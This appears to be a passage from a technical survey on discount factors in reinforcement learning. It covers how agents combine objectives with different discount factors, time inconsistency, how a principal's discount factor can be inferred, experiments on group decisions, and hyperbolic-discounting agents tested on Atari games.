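A discount factor is sometimes part of the goal. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) gives the example of an agent that manages type 2 diabetes. A patient may want aggressive control of blood sugar before an important event and a more conservative approach at other times, so the paper proposes letting users adjust the discount factor γ. If a patient and an insurer disagreed about γ because they wanted different treatment, their goals would conflict and the theorems would apply in full.

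In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) list two sources of discounting besides impatience: the risk of never collecting a later reward, and changes in the standard by which people measure rewards. On the first, they note that γ often stands for the probability that the interaction continues for another step. If an agent stops with probability 0.1 after each step and does not otherwise discount, its expected total reward equals the expected discounted total of an agent that never stops and uses γ = 0.9.

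Reading γ this way changes the work-and-play problem. The following figures extend Pitis's example and do not come from the paper. Suppose that after each day the console breaks permanently with probability 0.5 and the job ends with probability 0.1, and that the agent cares equally about rewards at every date. If the agent doesn't learn when either event happens, each day of play or work is worth the same as before, so the best plan is still to play once and then work, which is worth 3.20. The updating rule's falling weights are now the probabilities that the console still works and the job still exists.

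If the agent can see whether the console works, it can do better. It should play until the console breaks and then work until the job ends, which yields 1.00 from play and 2.45 from work. While the console and the job both last, it plays every morning, as the procrastinator does, but it is now following its original plan. An ordinary Markov reward is enough, provided the state records whether the console and the job are still going. So objectives don't truly conflict if their discount factors differ only because the objectives may end at different times.

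Both principals may also share the same risk. If one engine owner uses a discount factor of 0.5 and the other uses 0.9 because they disagree about when the bus line will close, their dispute is about a probability. The agent can apply its own estimate to both, as Pitis does with other differences in belief.

Changes in the standard of measurement are even easier to handle. If prices rise by 3% a year, an owner who cares about purchasing power will seem to discount cash by an extra factor of about 0.97 each year. Restating both owners' rewards in purchasing power removes that difference.

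These explanations probably don't account for all impatience. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in people and animals. They think other circumstances, such as poverty and volatile rewards, explain much of the rest.

### Settings that help the agent learn

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard mathematical reasons for keeping γ below 1. If rewards are bounded, their discounted sum stays finite even over an infinite future. Each full round of Bellman updates also brings different value estimates closer together, multiplying the largest error by at most γ. Reducing the error to 1% of its original size therefore takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

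Any factor below 1 keeps the sum finite, so two designers who chose 0.99 and 0.995 for this reason could settle on either, as long as it is high enough. As Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi (2024) explain in *What is Your Discount Factor?*, every finite decision process has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors above some threshold. In the bus-engine example the threshold is about 0.61, so a manager with either 0.99 or 0.995 replaces worn engines.

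A lower γ also makes the agent's estimates less noisy, but it shortens the agent's horizon. If every reward carries independent noise of the same size, the variance of the discounted sum is proportional to 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found that larger discount factors made long-range planning easier but learning less stable. By one of its measures, the most effective approach was to keep the default γ of 0.99 and shift the rewards instead.

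*Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) avoids the trade-off by repeating each action for k steps and discounting once per k steps. The effective discount factor per original step is γ to the power 1/k. With γ = 0.9 and k = 10, this is 0.9895, so the agent is far more patient than one that discounts by 0.9 at every original step. Two objectives can therefore appear to differ in patience only because their steps have different lengths.

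A low γ can also act as regularisation, keeping the agent from fitting chance patterns in limited data. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) mentions this benefit but adds that lowering γ is not feasible when the goal is distant and rewards are rare. A reward 200 steps away keeps 13% of its value at γ = 0.99 and less than a billionth at γ = 0.9.

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) provides the clearest case of γ as a training tool. A diffusion model turns noise into an output, such as an image, over many steps, and the paper's method scores only the finished output. The method uses γ to give early steps less credit for that score. Because the whole score comes at the end, this γ cannot represent a preference for earlier rewards.

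When γ is used for any of these purposes, two objectives with different factors need not conflict. The designer can choose one factor for judging the result and use others in training where they help. However, an agent that adds up values calculated with different factors will behave as in the earlier examples, whatever the designer's reasons for choosing those factors. For example, the procrastinator would play forever even if the discount factor of 0.5 for play were only a training setting.

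### Average reward

If nobody wants future rewards discounted, the agent could instead maximise its average reward per step. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik et al., 2019) argues for this in continuing tasks, which have no natural end. The argument is strongest when the agent uses function approximation, where a formula of limited capacity, such as a neural network, replaces a full table of values or actions. A full table can represent a policy that is best from every starting state. If a limited network can only represent policies that are better from some states and worse from others, choosing the best one requires deciding how much each state matters.

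A natural choice is to average a policy's discounted value over states, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. The expected reward at every step is then the policy's average reward, r, so the averaged value is r/(1 − γ). Since 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, γ does not affect which one is best.

Averages are also easy to combine. The agent can maximise the average of w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, which is an ordinary Markov reward, whatever discount factors the objectives had before. But an average ignores delay. In the hotel example, each owner gets a long-run average of $6 million a year whether the hotel expands now or in fifty years, so Alice and Bob no longer disagree about when to expand.

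Discounting is also more coherent than the title of Naik and colleagues' paper suggests. A designer who knows where the agent will start can compare policies by their discounted value from that state, as both Pitis and Bahmani and colleagues do in their examples. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) takes up the 2019 argument and treats this dependence on the starting state as a defect, because learning in a continuing task should not depend on that state in the long run. That seems right for a robot that patrols a building for years, but it is much less convincing for two sisters sharing an inheritance, who care a good deal about what happens first.

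### Discount factors that vary by state

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) attaches the discount factor to each transition instead of to the whole problem. A factor of 0 on a transition cuts off all later rewards, which marks the end of an episode, so one formula covers tasks that end and tasks that don't.

Pitis grounded this idea in preferences in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The paper's axioms yield the factor γ(s, a) that appears in the impossibility proof, and this factor can exceed 1. Bowling and colleagues keep the factor between 0 and 1 and prove that preferences determine it for every transition, so a designer who has fully specified the goal has no discount factor left to choose.

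A discount factor above 1 at some steps need not make the total reward infinite. Benthall and Lujan describe a condition, due to John Stachurski and Junnan Zhang, that requires the discount factor to be below 1 on average in the long run but not at every step. When it holds, the Bellman equation still identifies the best policy, and the usual algorithms converge. For example, if an agent alternates between two states with factors of 1.2 and 0.7 and earns 1 at every step, each round trip multiplies later rewards by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. The total is then finite, at 13.75 from the first state and 10.63 from the second. With factors of 1.5 and 0.7, the product would be 1.05, and the total would grow without limit.

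A single objective can have a varying discount factor and still be time consistent. Suppose a warehouse robot alternates between a charging bay and the warehouse floor, and its delivery objective has a factor of 0.5 in the bay and 0.9 on the floor. Given a choice between 1 now and 1.5 a step later, the robot takes the 1 in the bay, where waiting is worth 0.75, but waits on the floor, where waiting is worth 1.35. These choices are consistent because the robot in the bay already plans to wait if the offer comes on the floor. From the bay, taking the 1 on the floor is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 and waiting there is worth 0.5 × 1.35 = 0.675. The bay's factor multiplies the value of every later option equally, so it can't change how the robot ranks them.

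Suppose the robot also has a cleaning objective, with a factor of 0.9 in both places. During each visit to the floor, the robot can either deliver, which is worth 1 to the delivery objective, or clean, which is worth 0.8 to the cleaning objective. Either way, it then returns to the bay.

| | Value on the floor | Value from the bay, one step earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 1.00 | 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.50 |
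| Clean | 0.80 | 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 |

If the robot adds the objectives with equal weights, it always leaves the bay planning to clean but then delivers instead. The two objectives have the same discount factor on the floor and differ only in the bay. Letting the combined factor vary by state would not help, as the impossibility proof showed. If cleaning also had a factor of 0.5 in the bay, it would be worth 0.40 from there and the robot would deliver as planned. Bahmani and colleagues draw the same distinction between their problem and earlier work on state-dependent discounting, in which everyone shares whatever factor applies at the time.

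The distinction matters for systems that learn their own discounting. *AdaGamma* (2026) learns a discount factor for each state, so the agent looks less far ahead in some regions than in others. Once the factors stop changing, an agent with a single objective can still be time-consistent. But adding up the values of several objectives, each with its own set of learned factors, would almost certainly create conflicts like the robot's.

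### Exploration bonuses and language models

Some agents already add up objectives with different discount factors. Random Network Distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018 for games with rare rewards, gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. It estimates the future game score with γ = 0.999 and the future bonus with γ = 0.99, then trains the agent on a weighted sum of the two. The team chose these factors by their results, as one would choose any training setting. They reported that a higher factor for the score improved results, while a higher factor for the bonus hurt exploration.

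Such an agent can still reverse its plans. Suppose a corridor forks and, after weighting, a key on one side is worth 0.6 in score and an unexplored room on the other is worth a bonus of 1. From 100 steps away, the key is worth 0.6 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.54 and the room 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, so an agent that maximised the sum would plan to take the key. Within 56 steps, it would prefer the room. The agent applies the same weights at every step, which is the second position, although its designers presumably did not choose that position as a view about fairness between score and novelty.

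The reversal may do little harm in this case. Novelty bonuses shrink as situations become familiar, the designers ultimately care about the score, and the exploration objective doesn't represent anyone's interests. But if the second objective were a customer's and did not fade, the same design would produce the same change of plan, and someone would be worse off.

Agent57, a 2020 DeepMind system that beat a human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari test, avoids the problem within each episode. It trains 32 policies, each with its own weight on a novelty bonus and its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999. Each policy applies the same discount factor to the game score and the bonus, so it follows the third position. A separate learning rule chooses the policy for each episode.

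The third position is also the default elsewhere. *AdaGamma* notes that most deep reinforcement learning methods use a single fixed discount factor. Language models are often trained with no discounting at all. The training method behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, gives each complete answer one score and credits every token (a word or piece of a word) equally, which amounts to γ = 1. The developers could therefore simply add together a reward for correct answers and a reward for keeping to one language.

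A common discount factor of 1 seems harmless here, because the user receives the answer as a whole and nobody values earlier tokens more than later ones. With a factor of 0.999 per token, a correct answer would keep 37% of its value after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000, so the model would learn to avoid long reasoning even when a problem needed it.

Delay matters more when an agent works for hours on behalf of several people, some of them in a hurry. A designer can often express this urgency without separate discount factors, for example by subtracting a fixed amount of reward per minute or by recording a deadline in the state. Both methods work with an ordinary Markov reward. They can't reproduce every difference in patience, but they may capture what people mean when they call a task urgent.

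### Finding out a principal's discount factor

If the discount factor γ is part of what a principal wants, the agent has to learn it. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues start from a principal whose policy, rewards and environment are known, and calculate which discount factors would make that policy optimal. In their simplest example, the principal chooses between a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and a reward of 1 at every later step. The second option is worth γ/(1 − γ), so if the principal chooses it, γ must be at least 1/2.

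For larger problems, the method relies on Richard Smallwood's 1966 result that the best policy changes only finitely many times as γ rises from 0 towards 1, and that each change affects the action in a single state. To find the limits of the range for a given policy, it is therefore enough to compare it with the policies that differ from it in one state. With ten states and three actions, there are 20 of these out of 59,049 policies. Each comparison involves solving a polynomial equation for the values of γ at which the two policies tie.

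A principal's choices may be consistent with a range of discount factors, and sometimes with more than one range. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork at which an agent should go left if the discount factor γ is very low or very high, and right if it is in between. A principal who goes left might therefore be extremely impatient or extremely patient.

Small mistakes by the principal greatly widen the range. In an example with four states, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues find a policy that is optimal only when γ is above 0.91 but achieves at least 90% of the best possible value at every γ above 0.09. So if the principal might be settling for 90%, an observer learns almost nothing about their patience from this policy.

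Watching the same principal in several environments helps narrow down its discount factor. In four simulations, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues changed the rewards and transition probabilities through 20 stages while the agent kept γ at 0.9. At each stage, they ruled out the discount factors that were inconsistent with any policy observed so far. The final ranges of possible discount factors were at most 0.04 wide, even with 100 states and 10 actions. But the agents optimised perfectly and never changed their discount factor, and the researchers knew every reward.

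An agent could also change the rewards to learn γ. Bahmani and colleagues cite a 2026 sequel, *Active discount factor elicitation via reward modification*. In the simple example, the agent could change the immediate reward from 1 to x, which would make the principal indifferent when γ = x/(1 + x). A principal who waits when x = 1 has a γ above 0.5, so the agent can try x = 3 next to test whether γ is above 0.75. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices narrow it to about 0.001.

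All this assumes that the agent knows what the rewards are worth to the principal. A principal who takes the immediate 1 might have a γ below 0.5, or a γ of 0.9 and value each later payment at less than 1/9. Giwa and Lee (2021) note that the rewards inferred from behaviour vary with the assumed discount factor, and propose estimating both together. Their method finds just one plausible pair, though, and Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues object that this pair may be only locally best. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a companion to Rawat's survey, covers the wider problem of inferring preferences and beliefs from behaviour.

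In Tannira and Bettencourt's model, a person should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, so slower growth looks the same as more impatience. They apply the model to retirement at four levels of education, with the same discount rate for everyone, based on the risk of death. The best age to retire ranges from about 62 to 67, and it is later for people with more education only because their wages follow different paths. An observer who ignored the wages would wrongly conclude that graduates are more patient. Tannira and Bettencourt recommend that experiments vary the growth of rewards separately from the risk of losing them.

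The principal's discounting may not be exponential either. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) infers a person's whole discount function from when they switch from one action to another, since the two should be equally valuable at that moment. It still assumes that the rewards are known and that the person chooses optimally. But people may not choose optimally. In *Complexity and Time* (2024), Enke, Graeber and Oprea found nearly the same hyperbolic pattern as in choices about delayed rewards when tasks required similar calculations but involved no delay, and the pattern was stronger in people whose choices were inconsistent. An agent that copied this pattern into its objective might be preserving people's arithmetic mistakes.

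Asking principals for their discount factors has a different weakness, which is that they may gain by lying. In the hotel example, Alice's true factor of 2/3 leads the agent to wait two years before expanding. If she claims 0.9, her reported gain from expansion rises from 2 to 23, and the agent expands at once. Her true value rises from 9.89 to 11.00, Bob's falls from 4.22 to 2.00, and the total falls from 14.11 to 13.00. An agent that inferred γ from her behaviour would be harder to fool, unless she knew it was watching her.

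## What experiments show about people deciding for groups

An agent that knows each principal's discount factor could try to combine the principals' objectives the way people do when they decide for a family or a committee. Economists have studied such decisions in laboratories, in household spending records and among health workers. The theorems already establish what happens when someone adds up values with different discount factors, so the studies mainly test whether people add up the values at all, and whether they later stick to their plans.

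### Planners in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked people to act as planners for others. With real delays, subjects could have borrowed or used savings while waiting for payment, so the payment date need not have affected when they consumed anything. Subjects might also have been inconsistent themselves, which would have made it hard to tell whether a reversal came from combining preferences.

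Jackson and Yariv's 2011 working paper describes a design in which coloured tokens stood for dates, so nobody had to wait. A group member with a discount factor of 0.9 got 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one.

Sixty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. After every round, the experimenters paired the subjects at random and paid each one as a member of the partner's group. A subject's choices therefore affected only somebody else's earnings. In one pair of choices, the planner decided between 105 tokens and 160 tokens one step later, first with the 105 available immediately and then with both options delayed by a step. These are the values in cents:

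| Option | Member 1 (γ = 0.2) | Member 2 (γ = 0.9) | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 after one step | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 after one step | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 after two steps | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

A planner who maximises the total picks the 105 in the first choice and the 160 in the second. More than a third of subjects made both of these choices. Subjects also faced two similar pairs of choices in which the members started with different amounts. Over all the pairs, 75% of subjects were classified as present-biased, and only one of the 60 treated every delayed choice like its immediate version. The others tended to be patient when the reward was immediate, or showed no regular pattern. The published article gives the same main figures as the working paper.

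Carelessness doesn't explain these results well. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would match all three pairs one time in eight, so about seven of 60 coin-tossers would have looked consistent.

Jackson and Yariv also estimated what the planners cared about. They scored each option as

a × (total payoff) − (1 − a) × (standard deviation of the payoffs)

where a = 1 describes a pure utilitarian, who looks only at the total. Just under a third of subjects behaved like this, and the rest also disliked inequality, most of them mildly. The best single value of a for everybody was 0.75. With that value, the formula matched about 72% of decisions, compared with 82% when each subject had a separate a and 50% for guessing.

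Inequality affects the choice in the example above. When both options are delayed, choosing the 160 raises the total by 20 but also raises the standard deviation by about 19, so a planner chooses it only if a is above roughly one half. A planner who cares mostly about equality takes the 105 both times, and these choices look consistent even if the planner ignored time.

Most subjects may not have thought about time either. They saw present values, as in the table, with the discounting already done. Jackson and Yariv ran extra sessions in which subjects saw the tokens and discount factors instead, and the choices were statistically indistinguishable. But subjects who saw only present values faced two separate problems of dividing money, and nothing showed them that one was a delayed version of the other. Choosing the larger total was sensible in each problem, and they had no reason to notice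 that the two choices might conflict.

### Why one-off choices cannot show a change of plan

Millner and Heal make the more basic objection that these choices test stationarity, not time consistency. Every subject compared fixed streams from a single starting date, and none chose a plan, saw its first part happen and then decided whether to continue. They conclude that the experiment gives strong evidence against stationarity, a result one should expect from any planner who accounts for differences in patience.

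The objection matters because the first and second positions give the same answers in Jackson and Yariv's experiment. Suppose a planner gives members 1 and 2 equal weight at the start and must name the smallest payment that would make up for losing 100 tokens one step earlier. The planner answers this question three times: today for 100 tokens available today, today for tokens available at the next step, and at the next step for tokens available then.

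| Planner | Today, for today | Today, for the next step | At the next step, for that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds to the first plan | 182 | 129 | 129 |
| Re-applies equal weights | 182 | 129 | 182 |
| Imposes the average factor, 0.55 | 182 | 182 | 182 |

The first two columns distinguish the planner who imposes a common factor from the other two planners. Only the last column shows whether a planner who asked for 129 in advance still accepts 129 when the time comes. Jackson and Yariv's data cover only the first two columns, so they don't show whether the present-biased subjects would have kept to their plans.

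Halevy's experiment, which put these three kinds of question to individual students, shows what a study of planners would need. Halevy raised the later payment in small steps and measured each student's impatience by the amount at which they switched to it. The sessions took place in weekly tutorials that the students had to attend anyway, so collecting a delayed payment took no extra effort. Even so, 19 of the 149 students who completed the first part of the main experiment did not complete the second.

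Paying students is harder when they answer the same question twice. If the experimenter pays for both answers, a student can spread out the money by choosing the early payment once and the late payment once. If the second question comes as a surprise, students may start to doubt what the experimenter tells them. In his main experiment, Halevy avoided both problems by using a coin toss to choose which answer counted, but this encouraged hedging. In the second treatment, he withheld the details of the later session instead.

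A study of planners would also have to pay the group its first instalment before asking the planner to choose again. Otherwise it could not test whether past payments affect the planner's second choice.

### Groups that vote

*Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon, 2013) reports a test of this kind on groups that decided for themselves. The researchers divided 60 people at the University of Rennes into 12 groups of five, which met three times at four-week intervals. At each meeting, the groups stated how much money they would need to receive sooner for it to be as good as €500 later, with either sum shared equally among the members. Individuals answered the same questions about €100. The groups held four straw polls before each vote, and the median vote became the group's answer.

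Ten of the 12 groups were mostly patient, meaning they would not accept less than the full €500 to get the money sooner. Only 30% of individuals were this patient. The groups also did not significantly violate stationarity, time invariance or time consistency, while individuals on average violated all three on some measures.

This is compatible with Jackson and Yariv's theorem, even though the groups seem to have combined different preferences and stayed consistent. A group that always asks for the full €500 does not discount, so it passes all three tests automatically. It has adopted the preferences of its most patient members, which the theorem allows. Of the people who were patient on their own, 78% got their way in more than four of the six group decisions, while none of the impatient people did.

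Other features of the experiment also made a finding of consistency more likely. The earliest payment always came a day after the session, so nobody could be tempted by immediate payment. With only 12 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate inconsistency. Greater patience also does not guarantee consistency. Denant-Boemont and colleagues cite two studies of couples who were more patient together than apart but still violated stationarity.

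The researchers combined the individual answers in the nine groups with complete data to simulate a planner's choices. The simulated planner was time inconsistent on one of the two measures. The individuals were also inconsistent on that measure, by about the same amount, so the planner's inconsistency may have come from theirs rather than from combining their discount factors.

In the version published in 2016, Denant-Boemont and colleagues report further tests and conclude that neither repetition nor the experience of choosing for other people explains the groups' consistency. They attribute it to the group itself, and find that exchanging information helped members converge. The result is therefore more relevant to committees that deliberate than to an agent that has to combine fixed discount factors.

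### Health workers who plan their visits

Pairs of workers in Pakistan showed the opposite pattern. Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, studied 425 female community health workers whose normal work includes visiting households to collect data on family planning. The workers decided how to divide these visits between two days a week apart, both alone and in randomly formed pairs. They made these decisions a week before the earlier day and again on the day itself.

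Each time, the workers chose at 15 different exchange rates. At a rate of 0.8, for example, each visit on the earlier day reduced the number on the later day by 0.8. The researchers randomly picked one of each worker's 30 decisions and carried it out, which gave the workers a reason to answer truthfully.

When individuals chose on the day, they gave themselves about 9% fewer visits for that day than they had planned, while pairs gave themselves about 13% fewer. The policy brief gives no standard errors, so it is hard to judge whether the gap between individuals and pairs is more than chance.

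The workers chose again a week later, so this study tests time consistency directly, unlike Jackson and Yariv's. It also measures the same people alone and in pairs. Pairing them at random avoids a problem with studying married couples, who may have chosen each other partly for their similar attitudes to money or grown more alike since.

The results are harder to connect to the theorems because the workers were inconsistent when deciding alone, while the theorems assume individuals who never reverse their plans. Chaudhry and Hussain find that a pair's present bias came mostly from its more present-biased member. Differences in the members' discount rates and bargaining power also helped explain it. Only the effect of different discount rates resembles the mechanism in the theorems. A pair that gives in to its more tempted member would reverse its plans even if both members had the same long-run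 discount factor.

The use of work instead of money may partly explain why these pairs behaved so differently from the groups in Rennes. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger gave the same people choices about both, and found very little time inconsistency with money but considerably more present bias with effort. People can save a payment that arrives today and spend it later, but they have to do a tiring task on the day itself. The groups also differed in size and in how they reached decisions, so no single difference can be credited with the whole result.

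### What couples buy

Experiments last weeks at most, and the stakes are small. Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014), in *Consume now or later?*, instead used survey data that tracked the same Spanish households' purchases over time. They tested whether any well-behaved utility function and discount rate could have produced a household's purchases at the prices it faced, so they did not have to assume a particular utility function.

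They first tested a model in which a couple behaves like one person, with a single constant discount rate and fixed bargaining weights. This is in practice the third position. They strongly rejected the model for couples, but it did significantly better for people living alone. If couples had failed the test only because individuals discount hyperbolically, single people should have failed it about as often.

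The next model gave each spouse a separate constant discount rate. Allowing a limited difference between the two rates was enough to account for 97.2% of the households. A smaller difference was enough for older couples than for younger ones, which Adams and colleagues interpret as a sign that the older couples were better matched.

A more flexible model always fits at least as many households, so part of the improvement is automatic. The survey also recorded what each household bought but not which spouse consumed it, so a household passes the test if any division of the private goods between the spouses fits the model.

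Adams and colleagues treat different discount rates as a source of time inconsistency in households and describe how a couple might come to renegotiate. An efficient plan favours the impatient spouse early and the patient one later, so the impatient spouse eventually has a reason to demand a larger share or threaten to leave, as Ada does ten years after the inheritance.

Millner and Heal read the same result as evidence that couples are time consistent. In Adams and colleagues' full-efficiency model, the couple maximises a weighted sum of the spouses' lifetime utilities, each discounted at that spouse's own rate. This is the lifetime form of the updating rule, so the couple never wants to depart from its plan. Adams and colleagues call the couple inconsistent only because their definition, like Jackson and Yariv's, includes time invariance.

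Millner and Heal's reading describes the model better, but the data support it only indirectly, because purchases don't show what a couple had intended to do. To observe a change of plan, researchers would also need a record of the earlier plan, such as a savings target or budget that the couple wrote down in advance.

### From how groups choose to how an agent should choose

These experiments can help predict behaviour. A company that sells an assistant to families would want to know whether couples tend to stick to their savings plans, and a board might want to know whether its successors will cancel a long project. The experiments can also show which compromises people find acceptable. For example, if most planners dislike inequality, principals may object to an agent that considers only the total benefit.

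These experiments help much less in deciding how the agent ought to combine objectives, partly because groups differ so much. The groups in Rennes moved towards their patient members, while the pairs in Pakistan moved towards the member with more present bias. An agent told to copy human groups would need some other standard to choose which groups to copy.

Copying people's choices could also mean adopting rules that few people would defend if they saw them written out. Jackson and Yariv estimate that between 15% and 25% of their planners cared mainly about the spread of payoffs. Under their formula, a planner with a = 0.2 would refuse to change payoffs of 80, 80 and 80 to 81, 81 and 120, although everybody would gain. Even a mild dislike of inequality is incompatible with Harsanyi's theorem, which requires a weighted sum. This may be a reason to question the theorem's axioms, but the planners'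 choices alone cannot show whether the axioms or the planners are mistaken.

Agreement among planners would not be enough either. If every planner in a well-designed study gave half of Bertha's savings to Ada, researchers would learn that people re-apply equal weights when they decide for others. But Bertha could still object that she had saved the money on the understanding that it was hers.

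## What learning agents gain or lose from hyperbolic discounting

Researchers can use learning agents to test whether a planner does better by holding to its first plan or by re-applying the same weights. An agent with hyperbolic discounting is in effect a group of agents with exponential discounting, so researchers can build two copies that differ only in how they weight the discount factors over time, let both play the same game, and compare the scores. Researchers can't make this comparison with couples or committees because they can't run the same group twice.

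### One value for each discount factor

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built an early agent of this kind from many "micro-agents". Each one discounted exponentially with its own factor, and the agent as a whole discounted hyperbolically. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, brought the idea to neural networks. They start from the integral

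∫₀¹ γᵏᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

which is the formula for an evenly spread population, extended to any k. Let Q(s, a; γ) be the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, with discount factor γ. Since the integral holds for the weight on every reward, it also holds for the whole sum:

hyperbolic value of (s, a) = ∫₀¹ Q(s, a; γᵏ) dγ

The hyperbolic value does not obey the Bellman recursion with a constant discount factor, but each Q function on the right-hand side does, so ordinary algorithms can learn these Q functions.

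An agent can't learn infinitely many values, so Fedus and colleagues replace the integral with a finite sum. They choose points g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on between 0 and 1, closer together near 1, and use

(g₁ − g₀) Q(s, a; g₀ᵏ) + (g₂ − g₁) Q(s, a; g₁ᵏ) + …

A single network computes the values for all the discount factors. Only a small output layer is separate for each factor, so adding factors takes little extra computation. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of these values and uses the same weights in the sum at every step, which makes it a naive planner of the second position.

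### Risks of unknown size

Fedus and colleagues justify hyperbolic discounting with an argument that the biologist Peter Sozou published in 1998. An agent that faces a known, constant risk of dying at each step should discount exponentially. If the risk is constant but unknown, the agent should average the discount factors for the possible risks. If those risks follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which is one natural choice, the average discount factor at delay t is exactly 1/(1 + kt).

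In a small test environment called Pathworld, the agent picks one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i has i² steps and a reward of i, and the risk of dying along the way varies from one episode to the next, with k = 0.05. The hyperbolic agent estimated the value of the paths almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best exponential agent. It also did fairly well with a wrong k. When the risks came from a uniform distribution, its error was only slightly lower than that of the best exponential agent (0.235 against 0.266).

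An exponential agent with γ = 0.975 still picked the best path, so its errors in valuing the paths did not affect its choice in this task. If only paths 2 and 8 were available, it would value path 2 at 1.81 and path 8 at 1.58 and choose path 2, even though path 8 is worth 1.90 and path 2 only 1.67.

Because the agent in Pathworld decides only once, it has no later chance to abandon its plan. In a longer task, the same justification would require the agent to keep track of time, because surviving longer is evidence that the risk is low. If the agent starts with a probability wᵢ that its chance of surviving each step is γᵢ, then after t steps Bayes' rule makes that probability proportional to wᵢγᵢᵗ. This is the first position's updating rule. With k = 0.05, the expected risk per step falls from 5% at the start to 2.5% after 20 steps and 0.8% after 100. An agent that returns to its original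 weights at every step behaves as if it had forgotten how long it has survived.

### Where the Atari gains came from

Fedus and colleagues then added their method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games. On 19 randomly selected games, with three training runs each, the hyperbolic agent beat the original in 14, sometimes by a wide margin.

However, the new agent differed from Rainbow both in acting on hyperbolic values and in learning to predict rewards over many horizons at once. To separate these effects, Fedus and colleagues trained another agent that learned the same predictions but acted on a single exponential value. It performed nearly as well as the hyperbolic agent, with no significant difference between them. The gain therefore seems to have come almost entirely from the extra predictions, which probably help the network learn more useful features of the game. Atari games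 also lack the hidden, varying risks that would give hyperbolic discounting an advantage.

The extra predictions did not help every agent. They improved a simpler agent, C51, in nine of ten games, but worked badly with the Rainbow component that determines which past experiences the agent learns from. Adding that component made the results worse in four of the ten games.

### Leaving out the clock

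Matthias Schultheis, Constantin Rothkopf and Heinz Koeppl criticised this method in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*. If S(t) is the weight on a reward at time t, measured from the start, an agent that has reached time t should weight a reward at a later time τ by S(τ)/S(t). With exponential discounting, this ratio depends only on the delay, τ − t. With any other curve, it also depends on t, so both the value of a state and the best action in it change as time passes. But Fedus and colleagues' agent has one fixed value and action for each state.

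In one of Schultheis and colleagues' simulations, an agent earns a steady income and can spend it for immediate reward or save it in a bank account that pays interest. The agent that keeps track of time spends at first, when the risk of the process ending may be high, and starts investing once it has survived long enough to expect a lower risk. An exponential agent's choice does not depend on time.

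Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) object more strongly in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that an agent with fixed weights optimises an objective that restarts at every step, so its policy may not be optimal for any single objective set at the beginning. They also repeat Schultheis and colleagues' objection that a fixed policy cannot produce the preference reversals seen in people.

In this complaint, "reversal" means answering the same offer differently at different dates, as a hyperbolic agent does if its clock runs from the first date. An agent with a fixed policy can't do this, but it does reverse in the sense economists usually mean, by planning to wait and then taking the smaller reward when the time comes. The agent with fixed weights may be the better model of a person who gives in to temptation every time.

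### The fifty-game test

Moghimi and colleagues correct the method by changing the weights at every step according to the first position's updating rule and giving the network the elapsed time as an input. This allows a deep learning agent to use precommitment.

The two kinds of agent were compared on 50 Atari games. Each agent learned from 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount, with three training runs per game. The consistent agent scored higher than the agent with fixed weights in 39 games, with a mean improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14%. The median is more reliable because a game in which the fixed-weights agent scores close to zero can produce a very large percentage, which inflates the mean.

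The consistent agent had a second advantage in this comparison because it could see the clock and the other agent could not. Moghimi and colleagues therefore trained a control agent that received the time but kept the fixed weights. They also trained two exponential agents without the clock. One learned a single value with γ = 0.99, and the other learned ten values but acted only on the one with the highest discount factor.

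| Agent compared with the consistent one | Sees the clock | Games in which the consistent agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, fixed weights | no | 39 of 50 | 18.14% |
| Hyperbolic, fixed weights | yes | 33 of 50 | 8.02% |
| Ten values, acts on the highest factor | no | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| One value, γ = 0.99 | no | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

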